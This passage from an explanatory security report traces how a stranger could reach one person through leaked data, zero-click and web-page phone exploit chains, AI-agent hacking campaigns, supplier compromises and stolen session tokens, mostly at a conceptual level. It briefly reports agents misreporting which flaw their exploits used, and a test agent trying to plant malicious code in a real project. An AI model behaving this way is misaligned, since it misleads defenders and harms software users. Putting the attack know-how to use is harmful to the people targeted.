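So far, the stranger has used only public details, but real attackers also use purchased and leaked data. Kim and colleagues note that they can buy email addresses on the dark web or through Telegram channels, and earlier breaches can also supply passwords and session tokens. Leaked personal facts are less dramatic, but they make both the story and the supposed secret more effective.

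Suppose Joan has never published her date of birth, but a shop where she once bought boots has leaked customer records that include it. A stranger with those records can now impersonate her to a help desk that verifies identity by date of birth. The date will remain useful to attackers because she can't change it as she could a leaked password. If the records also list her order, the stranger can send her a phishing message that mentions the boots.

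The Instagram case shows how one breach can help an attacker carry out another. According to Meta, the information potentially accessible in the accounts included dates of birth, phone numbers, email addresses and private messages. An attacker who started with a public user name could have learned the answers to another company's security questions and how the victim writes to friends.

The line between public and leaked data is also less clear than it sounds. Data aggregators compile personal information and may sell it legally, so a home address that Joan never posted can still be public in practice. Deleting information doesn't reliably make it private again, either. In cases that Chen and colleagues examined, AI search services still showed profiles, some with phone numbers, after people had deleted the original posts.

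An attacker limited to Joan's four public details is therefore weaker than many real ones. Lee and colleagues deliberately made the same choice, and describe their results as a lower bound on what real attackers could achieve. If this attacker can get past a check, almost anyone can, but if they fail, someone who has bought the shop's customer records may still succeed.

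## Software flaws in phones and computers

An attacker who exploits a software flaw doesn't have to pass an identity check. If Joan's phone mishandles an incoming message badly enough, her phone number may be all the attacker needs to know about her. Most flaws require more, such as Joan opening a web page or the attacker already having a program running on her device.

### What a flaw requires of the attacker

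The usual way to rate a flaw is FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System*, or CVSS. FIRST is a US nonprofit that supports the teams who respond to security incidents. CVSS produces a severity score from 0 to 10, but the separate ratings behind the score are more useful for Joan's case. Rapid7 (2023), a security firm, lists the ratings in version 4.0, and three of them describe what an attacker needs:

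- Attack vector is where the attacker has to be. The values are network (anywhere that can reach the device over the internet), adjacent (the same local network), local (on the device itself) and physical (holding it).
- Privileges required is the access the attacker must already have, which can be none, low (an ordinary user's) or high (an administrator's).
- User interaction is what the legitimate user has to do, which can be nothing, something passive such as viewing a page, or something active such as accepting a warning.

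Tenable, another security firm, points out that earlier versions recorded only whether the user had to do anything. The table gives typical ratings for four common cases, though individual flaws vary.

| Case | Attack vector | Privileges required | User interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-click | Network | None | None |
| Visit to a web page | Network | None | Passive |
| Opened file | Local | None | Usually active |
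| Local flaw | Local | Low | None |

CVSS rates a flaw triggered by opening a file as "local", even if the file comes from another continent, because the flawed program reads the file on the device after the user opens it. The attacker still needs no access beforehand. If Joan's spreadsheet program had such a flaw, a stranger could email her a doctored price list and wait. Her job at a builders' merchant includes opening price lists from strangers, so the need for her to open the file wouldn't protect her much.

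An attacker can exploit a local flaw only if they are already running a program on the device as an ordinary user. A stranger who has only Joan's public details can't meet that condition, however severe the flaw is.

CVSS rates one flaw at a time, but an attack that ends in full control of a phone usually combines several. The first flaw determines what the attacker needs at the start. If it is zero-click, the attacker can exploit it remotely and then use local flaws to gain full control.

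### From a text message to the whole phone

Google Project Zero built its attack on the Pixel 9 partly to settle two questions that phone makers and security researchers had raised. One was whether anyone except the best-resourced attackers could still carry out a zero-click attack on a modern Android phone. The other was whether an attacker could make practical use of controlling an audio decoder, the component that turns a compressed sound file into sound.

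The attacker first sends an audio attachment to the victim's phone number, and Google Messages automatically decodes it for transcription. The decoder, made by Dolby, miscalculated how much memory to set aside for part of the file. A malicious file could therefore make the decoder write data beyond that memory. By overwriting the right values, the attacker could then make the decoder run their own code.

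A single attempt usually failed because Android places programs at partly random positions in memory, and the exploit had to guess one value with 16 possibilities. But a wrong guess only crashed the decoder, which restarted about three seconds later, so an attacker could keep sending the message until it worked.

The attacker was still confined to the decoder's sandbox. But the sandbox let the decoder use a driver for the phone's video hardware, and the second flaw, in that driver, let the attacker reach the kernel. In CVSS terms, the attack combined a zero-click flaw with a local one.

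Automatic transcription let an attacker reach the Dolby decoder without persuading the owner to play the file. It also exposed far more software than transcription needed. Google Project Zero found that Google Messages tried every decoder on the phone, although nearly all voice messages use a handful of formats. Dolby's formats are mainly for films and television, and Android phones can't record in them. The team recommended keeping rarely used decoders away from incoming messages, which would remove the danger while keeping automatic transcription.

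The same researchers later adapted the attack to the Pixel 10. They reused the decoder flaw, mostly by recalculating positions in memory, but needed a replacement for the driver flaw because the new phone didn't contain that driver, though it had another from the same developers (Project Zero, 2026).

| | Finding the flaw | Building the exploit |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel 9, decoder | Less than two days, after about three weeks of preparation | Eight person-weeks |
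| Pixel 9, driver | Less than a day, after about four weeks building an analysis tool | Three weeks for a basic version |
| Pixel 10, decoder | Already known | Minor changes |
| Pixel 10, driver | Two hours | Less than a day |

Some of the most experienced people in the field achieved these times, and a beginner could not have matched them. The times also exclude work on other audio decoders, which the team examined with mixed results. They are still short for an attack that gives complete control of a phone, and the team was surprised by how little effort it took.

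Getting the flaws fixed took longer than finding them. The team reported the decoder flaw to Dolby in June 2025 and published it in October. Samsung released the first fix for any Android phone in November, 139 days after the report. Pixel phones did not get a fix until January 5, 2026, 82 days after the flaw became public.

Android's severity ratings may have contributed to the delay. Android at first rated both flaws "moderate". It marked down the decoder flaw because the decoder runs in a sandbox, and the driver flaw because an attacker would first have to get into a restricted part of the phone. Each rating was reasonable if the other barrier held, but an attacker who combined the flaws could get past both barriers. Samsung rated the decoder flaw "critical", and Android has since changed its rules so that similar flaws will get that rating.

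The Pixel attacks are the clearest evidence that a public detail, such as a phone number, can be enough to reach a target. If Joan had owned a vulnerable Pixel in December 2025, an attacker with this exploit would have needed her number and would have had to know or guess her phone's model and software version, because the exploit has to match both. On the wrong phone, it would most likely just crash the decoder.

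### WeWorm

The WeChat worm described earlier, which Calif demonstrated in September 2026, was also zero-click. The victim did not have to answer the call, and would have heard nothing if they had. However, the worm worked only between people on each other's friend lists. In the demonstration, it spread from an Android phone to an iPhone and then to a second Android phone, and each takeover needed only seconds.

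Calif's engineers learned of the flaw on July 23, after the company's AI had found it. Calif's summary gives two days for the first exploit and a week for the worm, but its detailed timeline is longer. The team finished an exploit for Android on July 30, one for the iPhone on August 2, and the polished worm on August 11. WeChat had banned the team's accounts for about four of those days, which explains part of the difference. The small team took under three weeks to do what Calif says would once have taken a larger team months.

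The exploit gave control of only the WeChat account, so it belongs with the account takeovers described earlier rather than with the Pixel attacks. Calif says it has found flaws in Android and iOS that could extend the attack to the whole device, but its published demonstration doesn't include them.

The friend-list requirement hinders a targeted attack more than an indiscriminate worm. The worm gets a new list of friends from every account it takes over, so it can keep spreading. An attacker who wants to reach Joan in particular must first take over a friend's account or get her to accept a friend request, which would be a user approval.

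WeWorm shows that AI can do most of the work of finding and exploiting a zero-click flaw in an app that almost everyone in China uses. Because of its friend-list requirement, it doesn't show that a phone number alone is enough, but nothing suggests that this requirement is typical of such flaws. Calif says WeWorm is the first in a series on messaging apps. With a similar flaw in an app that accepts calls from strangers, an attacker would need only the target's address.

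### Attacks that wait on a web page

Zero-click flaws are the most convenient for an attacker, but the two largest sets of iPhone exploits that Google described in 2026 both required the victim to load a web page. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Coruna* (2026) describes the first set. The second is DarkSword, discussed earlier, which goes from a web page to stolen passwords within minutes.

| | Coruna | DarkSword |
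|---|---|---|
| Affected iPhone software | iOS 13.0 to 17.2.1 | iOS 18.4 to 18.7 |
| Contents | 23 exploits, forming five complete chains | Exploits for six flaws |
| Google first saw it | February 2025 | November 2025 |
| Known users | A spyware company's customer, suspected Russian spies, criminals operating from China | A spyware company's customers, suspected Russian spies, another group that targeted Saudi users |
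| Fixes | Complete before Google saw the kit in use | Complete with iOS 26.3 |

Coruna contained so many exploits because Apple had repeatedly changed its software over the four years the kit covered. When a phone loaded the page, a script identified its model and software version and selected a matching exploit. An attacker therefore didn't need to know in advance which iPhone the victim had, provided it was old or outdated.

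The kit's users became less selective during 2025. In February, Google caught a surveillance company's customer using parts of it in what Google describes as highly targeted operations. That summer, the suspected Russian group hid the kit on Ukrainian websites, including those of shops and local services, and served it only to selected iPhone users in one area. By the end of the year, criminals had put it on many fake Chinese websites, mostly about finance, and attacked any vulnerable iPhone used to visit them. Their software searched for cryptocurrency wallets and notes containing phrases such as "bank account".

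Google doesn't know how the kit passed between these groups but suspects a market in second-hand exploits. For Joan, the kit's spread matters more than the quality of its code, because an attack first used on a few carefully chosen people later reached anyone with an outdated iPhone who opened a malicious web page.

The DarkSword exploit chain affected newer phones. Hundreds of millions of iPhones were running vulnerable versions of iOS, according to SiliconANGLE's *Researchers discover zero-day DarkSword exploit chain in iOS 18* (2026). Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Proliferation of DarkSword* (2026) describes six flaws, but an attack on any one phone needed only five, because two of them did the same job on different versions of iOS. The first flaw in an attack let a web page corrupt the browser's memory, and the second got around a check that should have stopped the attacker's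 code from running. The third and fourth carried the attack out of the browser, first into the part of the phone that draws graphics and then into a service that plays media. The fifth gave the attacker control of the kernel.

Some of the attackers using DarkSword didn't seem to understand it very well. One group's version sent the exploit for iOS 18.7 to every iPhone, whatever software it was running. Another left in a setting with a Russian comment that amounted to "if this is still needed, just set it". Developing DarkSword took considerable skill, but the groups using it needed much less.

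An attacker who knows only Joan's public details also has to get her to visit the page. They can text her a link, but the message has to persuade her to open it. The Ukrainian operation avoided that problem by putting the exploit on websites that people already used, although the attackers had to break into those websites first. In both cases, the entry point is still a flaw in the phone's software. Joan doesn't approve anything by reading a page, and she may have no reason to suspect the page.

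### A thousand flaws that need a way in

The 948 working Linux exploits mentioned earlier came from a search that OpenAI ran in October 2026, and they show how cheaply AI can now find local flaws. Each exploit uses a local flaw that can give an ordinary user "root" access, which means almost complete control of the machine. OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root* describes the automated system behind the search, which also produced a patch for each flaw.

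Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s upcoming AI model built 948 working Linux root exploits* (2026) gives the details. The kernel has more than 40 million lines of code, so one group of AI agents first picked out the parts that ordinary users could reach and that mattered for security, about 7% of the total. The later stages narrowed the results:

| Stage | Result |
|---|---|
| Agents read the selected code for 12 hours | 2,308 possible flaws |
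| Agents tried to trigger each one, over 30 hours | 1,724 reproduced |
| Agents wrote exploits for the most promising | 1,169 that gave root access |
| Exploits of the same flaw grouped together | 948 distinct flaws |

The run cost $1,213,430 in model usage fees, or about $1,280 per distinct flaw, excluding the salaries of the people who built the system and check its results. The target machines had the standard protections of an ordinary Linux desktop switched on, which makes the exploits more convincing than ones written for a weakened test system.

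In an early run, the agents claimed 200 successful exploits, but human reviewers found that 20 of them had gained root access through an unknown flaw other than the one assigned. These exploits would still have worked for an attacker, but the misreporting could have led a defender to patch the wrong code. OpenAI then added an independent check that each exploit used the intended flaw.

Progress over the year was fast. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026), published in June, reported that an older model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, had produced 24 local exploits for the Linux kernel. The October total is about forty times as high. The June figure may come from a smaller effort, so the models may not have improved by that much.

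None of the 948 Linux kernel flaws would let a stranger into Joan's laptop, even if it ran Linux. Cybernews' *OpenAI's agent uncovers 1K Linux kernel flaws, saving millions of dollars* explains that such local flaws help an attacker who already has limited access to gain more, and the stranger has none.

Some of the flaws may not affect phones either. Android uses the Linux kernel, but OpenAI tested a desktop system, and Android's sandboxes prevent apps from using many of the functions that a desktop program can call. Phones also have their own weaknesses. Both driver flaws in the Pixel attacks were in code written for particular hardware, and since 2023 Google has detected attackers using 16 flaws in Android drivers.

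Cheap local flaws still matter to Joan because they make each way in more valuable. An attacker who has gained control of one app, as Calif did with WeChat, needs a local flaw to go further. If AI can supply one for the price of a good laptop, the main difficulty becomes finding the first flaw. AI is making progress on finding those too. In June, OpenAI said that about a week of work on the browser engine in Safari, where both Coruna and DarkSword began, had turned up more than ten exploitable flaws.

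### How well the defences work

The strongest evidence supports installing updates promptly. Ars Technica's *Feds take notice of iOS vulnerabilities exploited under mysterious circumstances* (2026) reports that Apple had already fixed every flaw in Coruna when Google saw attackers using the kit. Every victim in those campaigns was therefore running outdated software. DarkSword was harder to avoid because for a time it used flaws that Apple had not yet fixed, but it too fails on phones running iOS 26.3 or later.

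An update can stop an attack by fixing one flaw in the chain, because each stage depends on the one before. How long the protection lasts depends on how quickly attackers can replace that flaw. On the Pixel 10, Project Zero could no longer use its driver flaw and needed about a day to find and exploit another. One fix can also stop several attacks. OpenAI reports that it found a flaw in the Firefox browser in 2026 and that Mozilla, Firefox's maker, patched it two days before a hacking contest. Five of the six teams that had planned to attack Firefox then withdrew, presumably because they relied on the same flaw.

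Joan can install an update only once her phone's maker offers it. According to Google Project Zero, Android updates can depend on mobile operators' approval, and some makers release security fixes late or never. Google can update some parts of Android directly through its app store, but the Dolby decoder was not one of them. Attackers can also use a fix to locate the flaw and build exploits against people who haven't updated yet.

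Apple's Lockdown Mode stopped Coruna in practice, because the kit checked for the setting and exited if it was on. The exploits might still have worked if the kit had tried them. Coruna also exited when the visitor was using private browsing, which mainly keeps a browser from saving history, so its developers may simply have wanted to avoid cautious users and security researchers. Google recommends Lockdown Mode against both kits for anyone who can't update, but it doesn't describe testing the setting against DarkSword.

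Apple has also made memory errors harder to exploit. The iPhone contains the same Dolby decoder with the same flaw, but Apple's version adds a check that blocks writing beyond the memory set aside. As of January 2026, Project Zero had not managed to exploit the flaw on an iPhone or a Mac. The check slows the decoder somewhat, but the team suggested that Dolby include it on every platform.

Newer iPhones also have a protection called Memory Integrity Enforcement, which uses memory tagging. The hardware labels each block of memory and stops a program that tries to use a block with the wrong label. This protection would not have stopped the decoder flaw by itself, because the Dolby software manages its own memory within one large block. Project Zero expects it would often have stopped a flaw like the one in the Pixel 9's driver.

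Attackers can sometimes avoid a protection instead of defeating it. iPhones refuse to run program files that lack an approved digital signature, and Coruna included five exploits to get past the defences that enforce this rule. DarkSword needed no such exploits because its developers wrote the entire attack in JavaScript, the programming language of web pages, which the browser can run without a signed program file.

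Pixel phones have had memory-tagging hardware since the Pixel 8, but Google turns it on only for people who opt into Advanced Protection, Android's high-security mode. Project Zero criticized Google for leaving most Pixel owners without a defence that their phones already contain. Advanced Protection probably would not have stopped the first stage of the Dolby exploit, for the same reason that Apple's memory tagging would not have. Coruna and DarkSword both attack iPhones, so they provide no evidence about the mode.

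Some protections were missing or ineffective. The Pixel 9 lacked a filter, present on several other Android phones, that limits the decoder's access to the kernel. Project Zero estimates that the filter would have added at least a month of work to the attack. Pixel phones are also supposed to load the kernel at an unpredictable place in memory, but a problem known since 2016 made the place predictable. If that problem had been fixed, the attack would have taken about six more weeks of work, and the team said it might then have given up on the driver flaw.

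Delays like these protect Joan only while an attacker's time is scarce, and AI has already helped researchers defeat several of these defences. Anthropic reports that it helped them defeat browser sandboxes and the random placement of the kernel in memory. It also helped defeat Lockdown Mode in work by OpenAI and Calif.

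## Internet-facing systems and suppliers

An attacker who can't get into Joan's phone may still get into a server that holds her data or sends software to her devices. A server is a computer that answers requests from other computers, and one that runs a public website has to answer requests from anyone. An attacker looking for flaws in Calder Timber's online shop starts by loading the same page a customer would, and needs no facts about Joan to begin.

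Servers are also easy to find. Several companies scan the whole internet and sell searchable lists of the machines that respond, often with the software each one runs. An attacker with an exploit for a particular program can use these lists to find machines running it in minutes, but there is no comparable list of which phone each person carries.

Staff and customers have to reach a company's servers from outside, so the company can't simply hide them. The examples in MITRE ATT&CK's *Exploit Public-Facing Application* include espionage groups that got in through software flaws in Microsoft Exchange mail servers and in Pulse Secure, which lets staff connect to the office network remotely.

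The entry point can also be a credential. *AI-driven hacking campaign breaches 600+ Fortinet devices* (Cimpanu, 2026) describes a Russian-speaking criminal who used commercial AI tools from January 2026 to break into more than 600 firewalls, devices meant to block unauthorized access to a network. The attacker got in by trying weak passwords on sign-in pages that the owners had left open to the internet.

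### How a fix reveals a flaw

When a software maker releases a security fix, anyone can compare the new version with the old one. Most of the code is the same in both, so the differences point to the flaw. Suppose an update to shop software adds a check on the length of file names. The old version probably mishandled long ones, so an attacker can try sending one to shops that haven't updated.

An expert used to have to compare the old and new versions of a program, separate the security fix from routine changes, work out what the old code did wrong and write an exploit. A language model can attempt all of these steps for every update to every popular program. It can also check its own work, because a correct exploit should succeed against the old version and fail against the new one.

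Attackers can start developing exploits within days of a flaw's disclosure. PaperCut, which makes print-management software, published a security advisory on August 27, 2026. Four days later, according to the security firm GreyNoise, an attacker who probably spoke Russian set AI agents to work on the flaws. The agents ran on a DeepSeek model inside Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. They downloaded the versions from before and after the fix, searched for published exploits, and tested their own exploits on patched and unpatched servers.

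| Time since the attacker began | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 hour 10 minutes | Agents compare the two versions and develop exploits |
| 1 hour 25 minutes | Agents have a list of 462 possibly vulnerable servers |
| 3 hours 55 minutes | First break-in, at an organisation in Australia |
| 6 hours 15 minutes | Full control of that organisation's network |
| 17 hours 45 minutes | Mass attack begins, with 11 organisations breached in 26 seconds |
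| 49 hours | Last recorded break-in |

The attacker broke into at least 440 PaperCut servers at 395 organisations in 48 countries. Nearly half of the servers belonged to schools, universities and other educational bodies, which GreyNoise attributes to PaperCut's customer base. The attacker had listed 28 countries to avoid, but the agents broke into servers in several of them, including nine servers in South Africa.

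After breaking in, the attacker collected credentials from 280 of the 440 servers but gained full control of the network at only 12 organisations. The agents could probably have taken over more networks, because the attacker never returned to many of the victims. Gaining full control took between five minutes and about two and a half hours.

Full control here means the powers of a domain administrator, who manages all the users and computers on a company's Windows network. If Calder Timber had been one of the 12, the attacker could probably have taken over Joan's work laptop without knowing her name or needing her to do anything. The attacker would have needed another way into her personal phone.

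### Four days to attack, and how long to patch

August 27 was a Thursday, and August 31 was a Monday and a public holiday in England. An organisation that installed updates weekly could easily have planned to update PaperCut on Tuesday, September 1, the day the mass attack began. At least 440 servers were still open five or six days after the advisory.

Some organizations take much longer than that to install fixes. GreyNoise found that the attacker completed the takeover of some networks by using two Windows flaws that had been public since 2021. The victims had left them unpatched for more than four years.

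Installing a fix takes time because an organisation has to learn that it exists, find every machine that needs it, check that the update won't break anything, and restart systems that people are using. AI can help with some of this work, but a school whose only technician is away for the holidays may still have to wait. Meanwhile, an attacker can use one working exploit against every organisation that still runs the unpatched program.

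Google's count of exploited zero-days, which patching can't stop, also rose to 22 in August 2026, from 11 per month earlier in the year and an average of eight per month in 2025 (Otto, 2026, *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*). One month is too little to establish a trend, and the count doesn't show how many of the 22 involved AI.

### What exploit_agent did

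The PaperCut attacker still had some part in the work, since GreyNoise's timeline records a request for permission to continue. The November 2026 issue of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* describes a system called exploit_agent that appeared to need no such permission.

Google found the system on a server that its operator had left exposed to the internet. The system connected several AI agents to commercial language models and to models running on the operator's own equipment. The agents compared the code of popular web applications before and after each fix to look for the flaw, then drafted an exploit and ran it. Google says this was the first time it had seen attackers go from finding a flaw to exploiting it without a person involved.

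exploit_agent's process starts from a fix, so it was mainly a way of attacking known flaws (n-days). NDTV's *Google Warns 'Era Of Autonomous AI Attacks Has Arrived'* makes this point and quotes Google's chief threat analyst, John Hultquist, who argued that attackers are still exploiting known flaws but can now do so much faster and more widely.

The server held data stolen from victims, along with scripts for guessing passwords, exploring internal networks and installing webshells. A webshell is a small program that lets an attacker control a web server remotely. One script removed webshells that rival attackers had left behind. Records of the victims suggested that the operator was mostly interested in French media, entertainment and education websites.

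This is good evidence that someone using the server had broken into real organisations, but weaker evidence that exploit_agent had done it. NDTV notes that Google doesn't say how many organisations were affected or establish that an exploit written by the system led to any of the thefts. The operator could have stolen the data with the password-guessing script, or by hand. The headline on Otto's article, which calls this the first fully automated AI cyberattack, therefore goes further than the published evidence.

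Two smaller details are also reasons for caution. Cybersecurity360's *Google scopre exploit_agent* reports that the material included an analysis of Spectra, an add-on for WordPress websites, but this shows only that the agents had examined Spectra's code. According to Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026), a Russian-language comment in a configuration file called the system a "pilot", so the operator may still have been trying it out.

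AI-written exploits often don't work. After the makers of PHP, a programming language that runs many websites, fixed two flaws on October 21, people published hundreds of supposed exploits within days, most of them useless and probably written by AI. Defenders had to check each one. An attacker with a system like exploit_agent can skip the checking, because they lose almost nothing by running a bad exploit against a stranger's website.

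Google says that automated attack tools currently give up stealth for speed, leaving distinctive traffic and traces in their code that help defenders catch them. A patient spy might not accept that risk, but a criminal who attacks a thousand shops can still succeed even if most of them notice.

### A hundred break-ins for $5,000

In October 2026, Snorre Fagerland, a researcher at the security firm NorForge, found about two dozen exposed control panels for Cairn, a free platform that coordinates AI agents. Cairn's author says it was not meant for hacking. According to NorForge, quoted in PYMNTS's *Hackers Use AI Agents to Do Hacking for Them* (2026), attackers give Cairn a target and an objective, and its agents investigate the target, look for weaknesses and try to break in.

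The panels were open, so Fagerland could watch the activity on them. The busiest user was a Chinese-speaking hacker who began on September 25 and targeted online shops in the United States, Canada, Australia and Japan. *AI agents targeted 1,200 websites and compromised more than 100*, a Reuters story in The Business Times, reports that the hacker's instructions ran to fewer than 100 Chinese characters. In about three weeks, the agents tried more than 1,200 sites and broke into those of more than 100 companies. A successful break-in typically took around 23 hours.

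Fagerland estimated that the campaign used about $5,000 worth of AI processing, or $50 per success, including the cost of failed attempts. The Russian-language article *ИИ-агенты взломали более 100 сайтов компаний* (2026) reports NorForge's estimate of about $5 per attempt, successful or not. It also reports an average success rate of about 10% across the groups that NorForge studied, although those groups had different aims.

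These figures are estimates, and they leave out the hacker's time and equipment. Some attackers pay even less because they use someone else's AI account. Help Net Security describes criminals who broke into companies' cloud systems to run language models, in some cases leaving the companies with more than $100,000 in charges in a day.

The entry point in TechRadar's *Chinese hacker hits over 100 company websites using AI agents* was a software flaw. The agents looked for ways to run code on each site without signing in. In one example that impressed Fagerland, they found nothing wrong with a large company's main application, so they searched public records for other systems connected to the company. They found a control panel and spent hours working out how to exploit a subtle flaw in it.

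The number of victims comes largely from the agents' own records, which Reuters also examined. SharkNinja, which makes home appliances, and two smaller businesses confirmed break-ins. The farm equipment maker Deere said it had dealt with the incident and had no sign that anyone had accessed sensitive information. The engine maker Cummins was still investigating a report about a supplier's website. Most of the others didn't reply, and Reuters couldn't determine how much data the hacker took.

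The hacker sometimes reached systems that held little of value. SharkNinja's affected site, for example, held only product support information. But an online shop's server may hold customers' addresses and orders, and attackers can plant code on its payment page that copies card numbers as people type them. Reuters mentions another series of AI-driven attacks, reported in September by the security firm Gambit, in which criminals breached 25 companies and stole at least 600,000 card records. If Joan had shopped at one of those companies, the criminals could have stolen her card details without attacking her phone.

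At $5 an attempt, a stranger with $100 could try about 20 companies that might hold something of Joan's. Calder Timber would be the obvious place to start. A success rate of 8% or 10% might not apply there, because the hacker in the Cairn campaign could target any shop and didn't need to break into a particular one.

Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, recorded a failed attack attempt by an agent running on a DeepSeek model. The agent chose a flaw in Langflow, a tool for building AI applications. The flaw had a severity score of 9.8 out of 10, and a working exploit was already public. The agent found 84 Langflow servers, but only one seemed vulnerable, and it lacked the settings that the exploit needed. The agent concluded that Langflow was a poor target and went looking for a flaw with more potential victims. That would not have helped an attacker who needed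 to get into that particular server.

### A zero-day that still needed a password

The first zero-day that Google attributed to AI also targeted internet-facing software. According to the May issue of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), criminals had an exploit that bypassed two-factor authentication in a popular free tool that administrators use to manage computers through a web page.

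The flaw was a mistake in reasoning. The developer had written an exception that let certain requests skip the second check, which contradicted the rule that everyone must pass it. Traditional testing tools mainly detect crashes and mishandled input, and this flaw caused neither. A language model can infer from the code what the developer intended and identify that the exception defeats it.

The exploit still required a valid user name and password, so the attack needed two entry points, a credential and a flaw. For an attacker who had already bought stolen passwords, however, the exploit would have removed the main obstacle to using them.

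Google inferred from the style of the code that the criminals had used AI. The code contained long explanatory comments, neat textbook formatting and a severity score that the model had apparently made up. Google was highly confident in this conclusion, although it didn't think the criminals had used its own model, Gemini. A person could write code like that, but criminals rarely have a reason to invent a severity score for their own exploit.

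The criminals planned to use the exploit against many victims at once. Google told the tool's developers, who released a fix, and thinks this may have prevented the attack. According to SiliconANGLE's *Google says criminals used AI to build a working zero-day exploit* (2026), the criminals' errors in implementing the exploit probably also hindered them. The case is therefore evidence that criminals can use AI to find a new flaw, but it provides little evidence of how much damage they can do with one.

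### Reaching a device through a company it trusts

Joan's devices regularly contact companies she has chosen to trust, and some she has never heard of. Her phone accepts updates from its maker, and any camera or thermostat she owns probably takes commands from its manufacturer's server. An attacker who controls that server or the update doesn't have to get past the defences meant to keep strangers out.

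In February 2026, the owner of a DJI robot vacuum cleaner wanted to steer it with a game controller and used an AI coding tool to work out how it communicated with DJI's server. The owner then signed in with the token for that one machine. The server accepted the token but didn't check which machine it belonged to, which gave the owner access to about 7,000 vacuum cleaners in other people's homes, including their cameras and floor plans.

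The entry point was a flaw in DJI's server. The owner had a valid credential for only one vacuum cleaner, but because of a missing check, it worked for thousands. The other owners could not have prevented this with better passwords. A stranger looking for Joan's vacuum cleaner would still have had to work out which of the 7,000 was hers, and could not have identified it from her name and phone number.

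Attackers can reach more devices by tampering with software before people install it, as they did with Axios. In March 2026, a criminal group called TeamPCP published malicious versions of LiteLLM, a package that connects programs to AI models. The group used a publishing credential it had stolen by tampering with a security scanner that LiteLLM's developers ran on their code.

The malicious versions of LiteLLM searched for more credentials, such as keys to cloud systems. Google Threat Intelligence Group says that attackers in cases like TeamPCP's tried to move from the compromised AI software into the wider network, where they could demand a ransom. Programmers and their employers were directly at risk. Joan would have been affected only if one of those employers held her data or made something she used.

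Attackers can also aim a malicious update at a few chosen people. In 2025, attackers broke into the server that hosted the website of Notepad++, a free text editor. When certain users' copies of the editor checked for an update, the attackers redirected them to a malicious one. Older versions of Notepad++ didn't check carefully enough that an update was genuine. The security firm Anomali reports that the attack reached fewer than two dozen machines worldwide, and links it to the espionage group Lotus Blossom. After losing direct access to the server, the attackers kept some access through stolen credentials. About six months passed between the first break-in and the final change of credentials.

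The table sets these cases beside two from earlier, the poisoned Axios package and the erased devices at Stryker.

| Case | Entry point at the supplier or employer | How it reached other people's devices |
|---|---|---|
| DJI vacuum cleaners | Flaw in the server | The server's existing connection to each machine |
| LiteLLM | Stolen credential | Programmers installed the new version |
| Notepad++ | Unclear at first, then stolen credentials | The editor's update check |
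| Axios | Approval by the maintainer, then a stolen credential | Programmers installed the new version |
| Stryker | Stolen administrator access, according to early reports | The employer's device management system |

AI played a clear part only in the vacuum cleaner case, where the owner wasn't trying to attack anyone. But nothing about the other attacks would prevent an AI agent from carrying them out. During a UK government test, one agent tried to plant malicious code in a real software project.

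To reach Joan this way, a stranger has to know which suppliers she relies on. Her employer's name helps, because a company's website often shows who built it and its job advertisements may mention the software its staff use. The suppliers behind her personal devices are harder to guess. The stranger would then have to break into a supplier that may be much better defended than Joan, without alarming its other customers. The Notepad++ attackers managed that for months, but they were a skilled espionage group with reasons to make the effort.

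Supplier attacks also complicate the advice to install updates quickly. The poisoned Axios releases were online only briefly, so a programmer who waited a day before installing anything new would have avoided them, but an administrator who waited five days to update PaperCut might have lost the server to an attacker. Joan is safer installing her phone's updates at once, because poisoned updates from a phone's maker are extremely rare.

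## Stolen credentials

An attacker who can't find a usable flaw can try to sign in instead. Joan's credentials aren't normally public, but criminals collect and sell credentials in bulk, and hers may be among them.

### What each kind opens

| Credential | What it opens | How long it works |
|---|---|---|
| Password | One account, plus any others where the owner used the same password | Until someone changes it |
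| One-time code | A single sign-in or recovery, usually together with a password | Usually a few minutes |
| Session token | An account whose owner has already signed in | Hours to months, depending on the service |
| Access key | Whatever a particular program may reach, such as a company's cloud storage | Until it expires or someone cancels it, possibly years later |

An access key identifies a program rather than a person. Joan probably doesn't have one, but Calder Timber's online shop may use one to reach its customer database. A program can't respond to a login code sent by text message, so a service that accepts an access key usually requires nothing else.

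A stolen session token can let an attacker bypass two-factor authentication. When Joan signs in to her mail, the server checks her password and a one-time code, then gives her browser a token, which the browser usually stores as a cookie (a small piece of data saved by a website). The browser sends the token with every later request, so the server doesn't repeat the checks. NIST's *Session Management* explains that people would look for workarounds if they had to prove their identity constantly.

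Someone who copies the token to another computer can therefore take over a session in which Joan has already passed both checks. Google's *Fighting cookie theft using device bound sessions* adds that the stolen copy keeps working after antivirus software removes the malware that took it. Signing out deletes the token from Joan's browser, but the thief's copy works until the server cancels the session. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Executive Edition* (2026) reports that stolen tokens often remain valid after the user signs out.

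NIST's rules require services to limit how long a session can last and how long it can stay idle. A thief can avoid the idle limit by using the account. NIST also warns that the tokens letting one app act for a user in another service may remain valid long after the user has left the app.

Joan's mail and photo backups are stored on her providers' servers, so an attacker with one of these credentials may be able to read them without access to her phone. Updating the phone or turning on Lockdown Mode doesn't prevent this.

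A stolen browser session can also give an attacker access to connected cloud applications without triggering another two-factor check, according to Help Net Security's *Over 575 malicious OpenClaw skills delivered malware to Windows and macOS* (2026). If Calder Timber uses a single sign-in for everything, the token that opens Joan's work mail might also open the company's shared files.

### Where attackers get them

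The simplest source of stolen credentials is a breach at another company. If a shop leaks its customers' email addresses and passwords, an attacker can try each pair at the large mail providers, and will get into the mailbox of any customer who used the same password for both. For the other customers, the attacker gets only the shop account. New leaks keep adding to the supply of passwords. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* covers more than 22,000 breaches up to October 2025. Attackers took credentials in 28% of the breaches where Verizon knew what kind of data they had taken.

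Attackers can also take credentials directly from the victim's computer with an infostealer, malware that copies saved passwords, session tokens and payment details and sends them to its operator. Infostealers are often hidden in counterfeit software. *Protecting Cookies with Device Bound Session Credentials* (Ackerman, Rubery and Ehinger, 2026) says that infostealers can also wait for the user to sign in to more accounts and take those tokens too.

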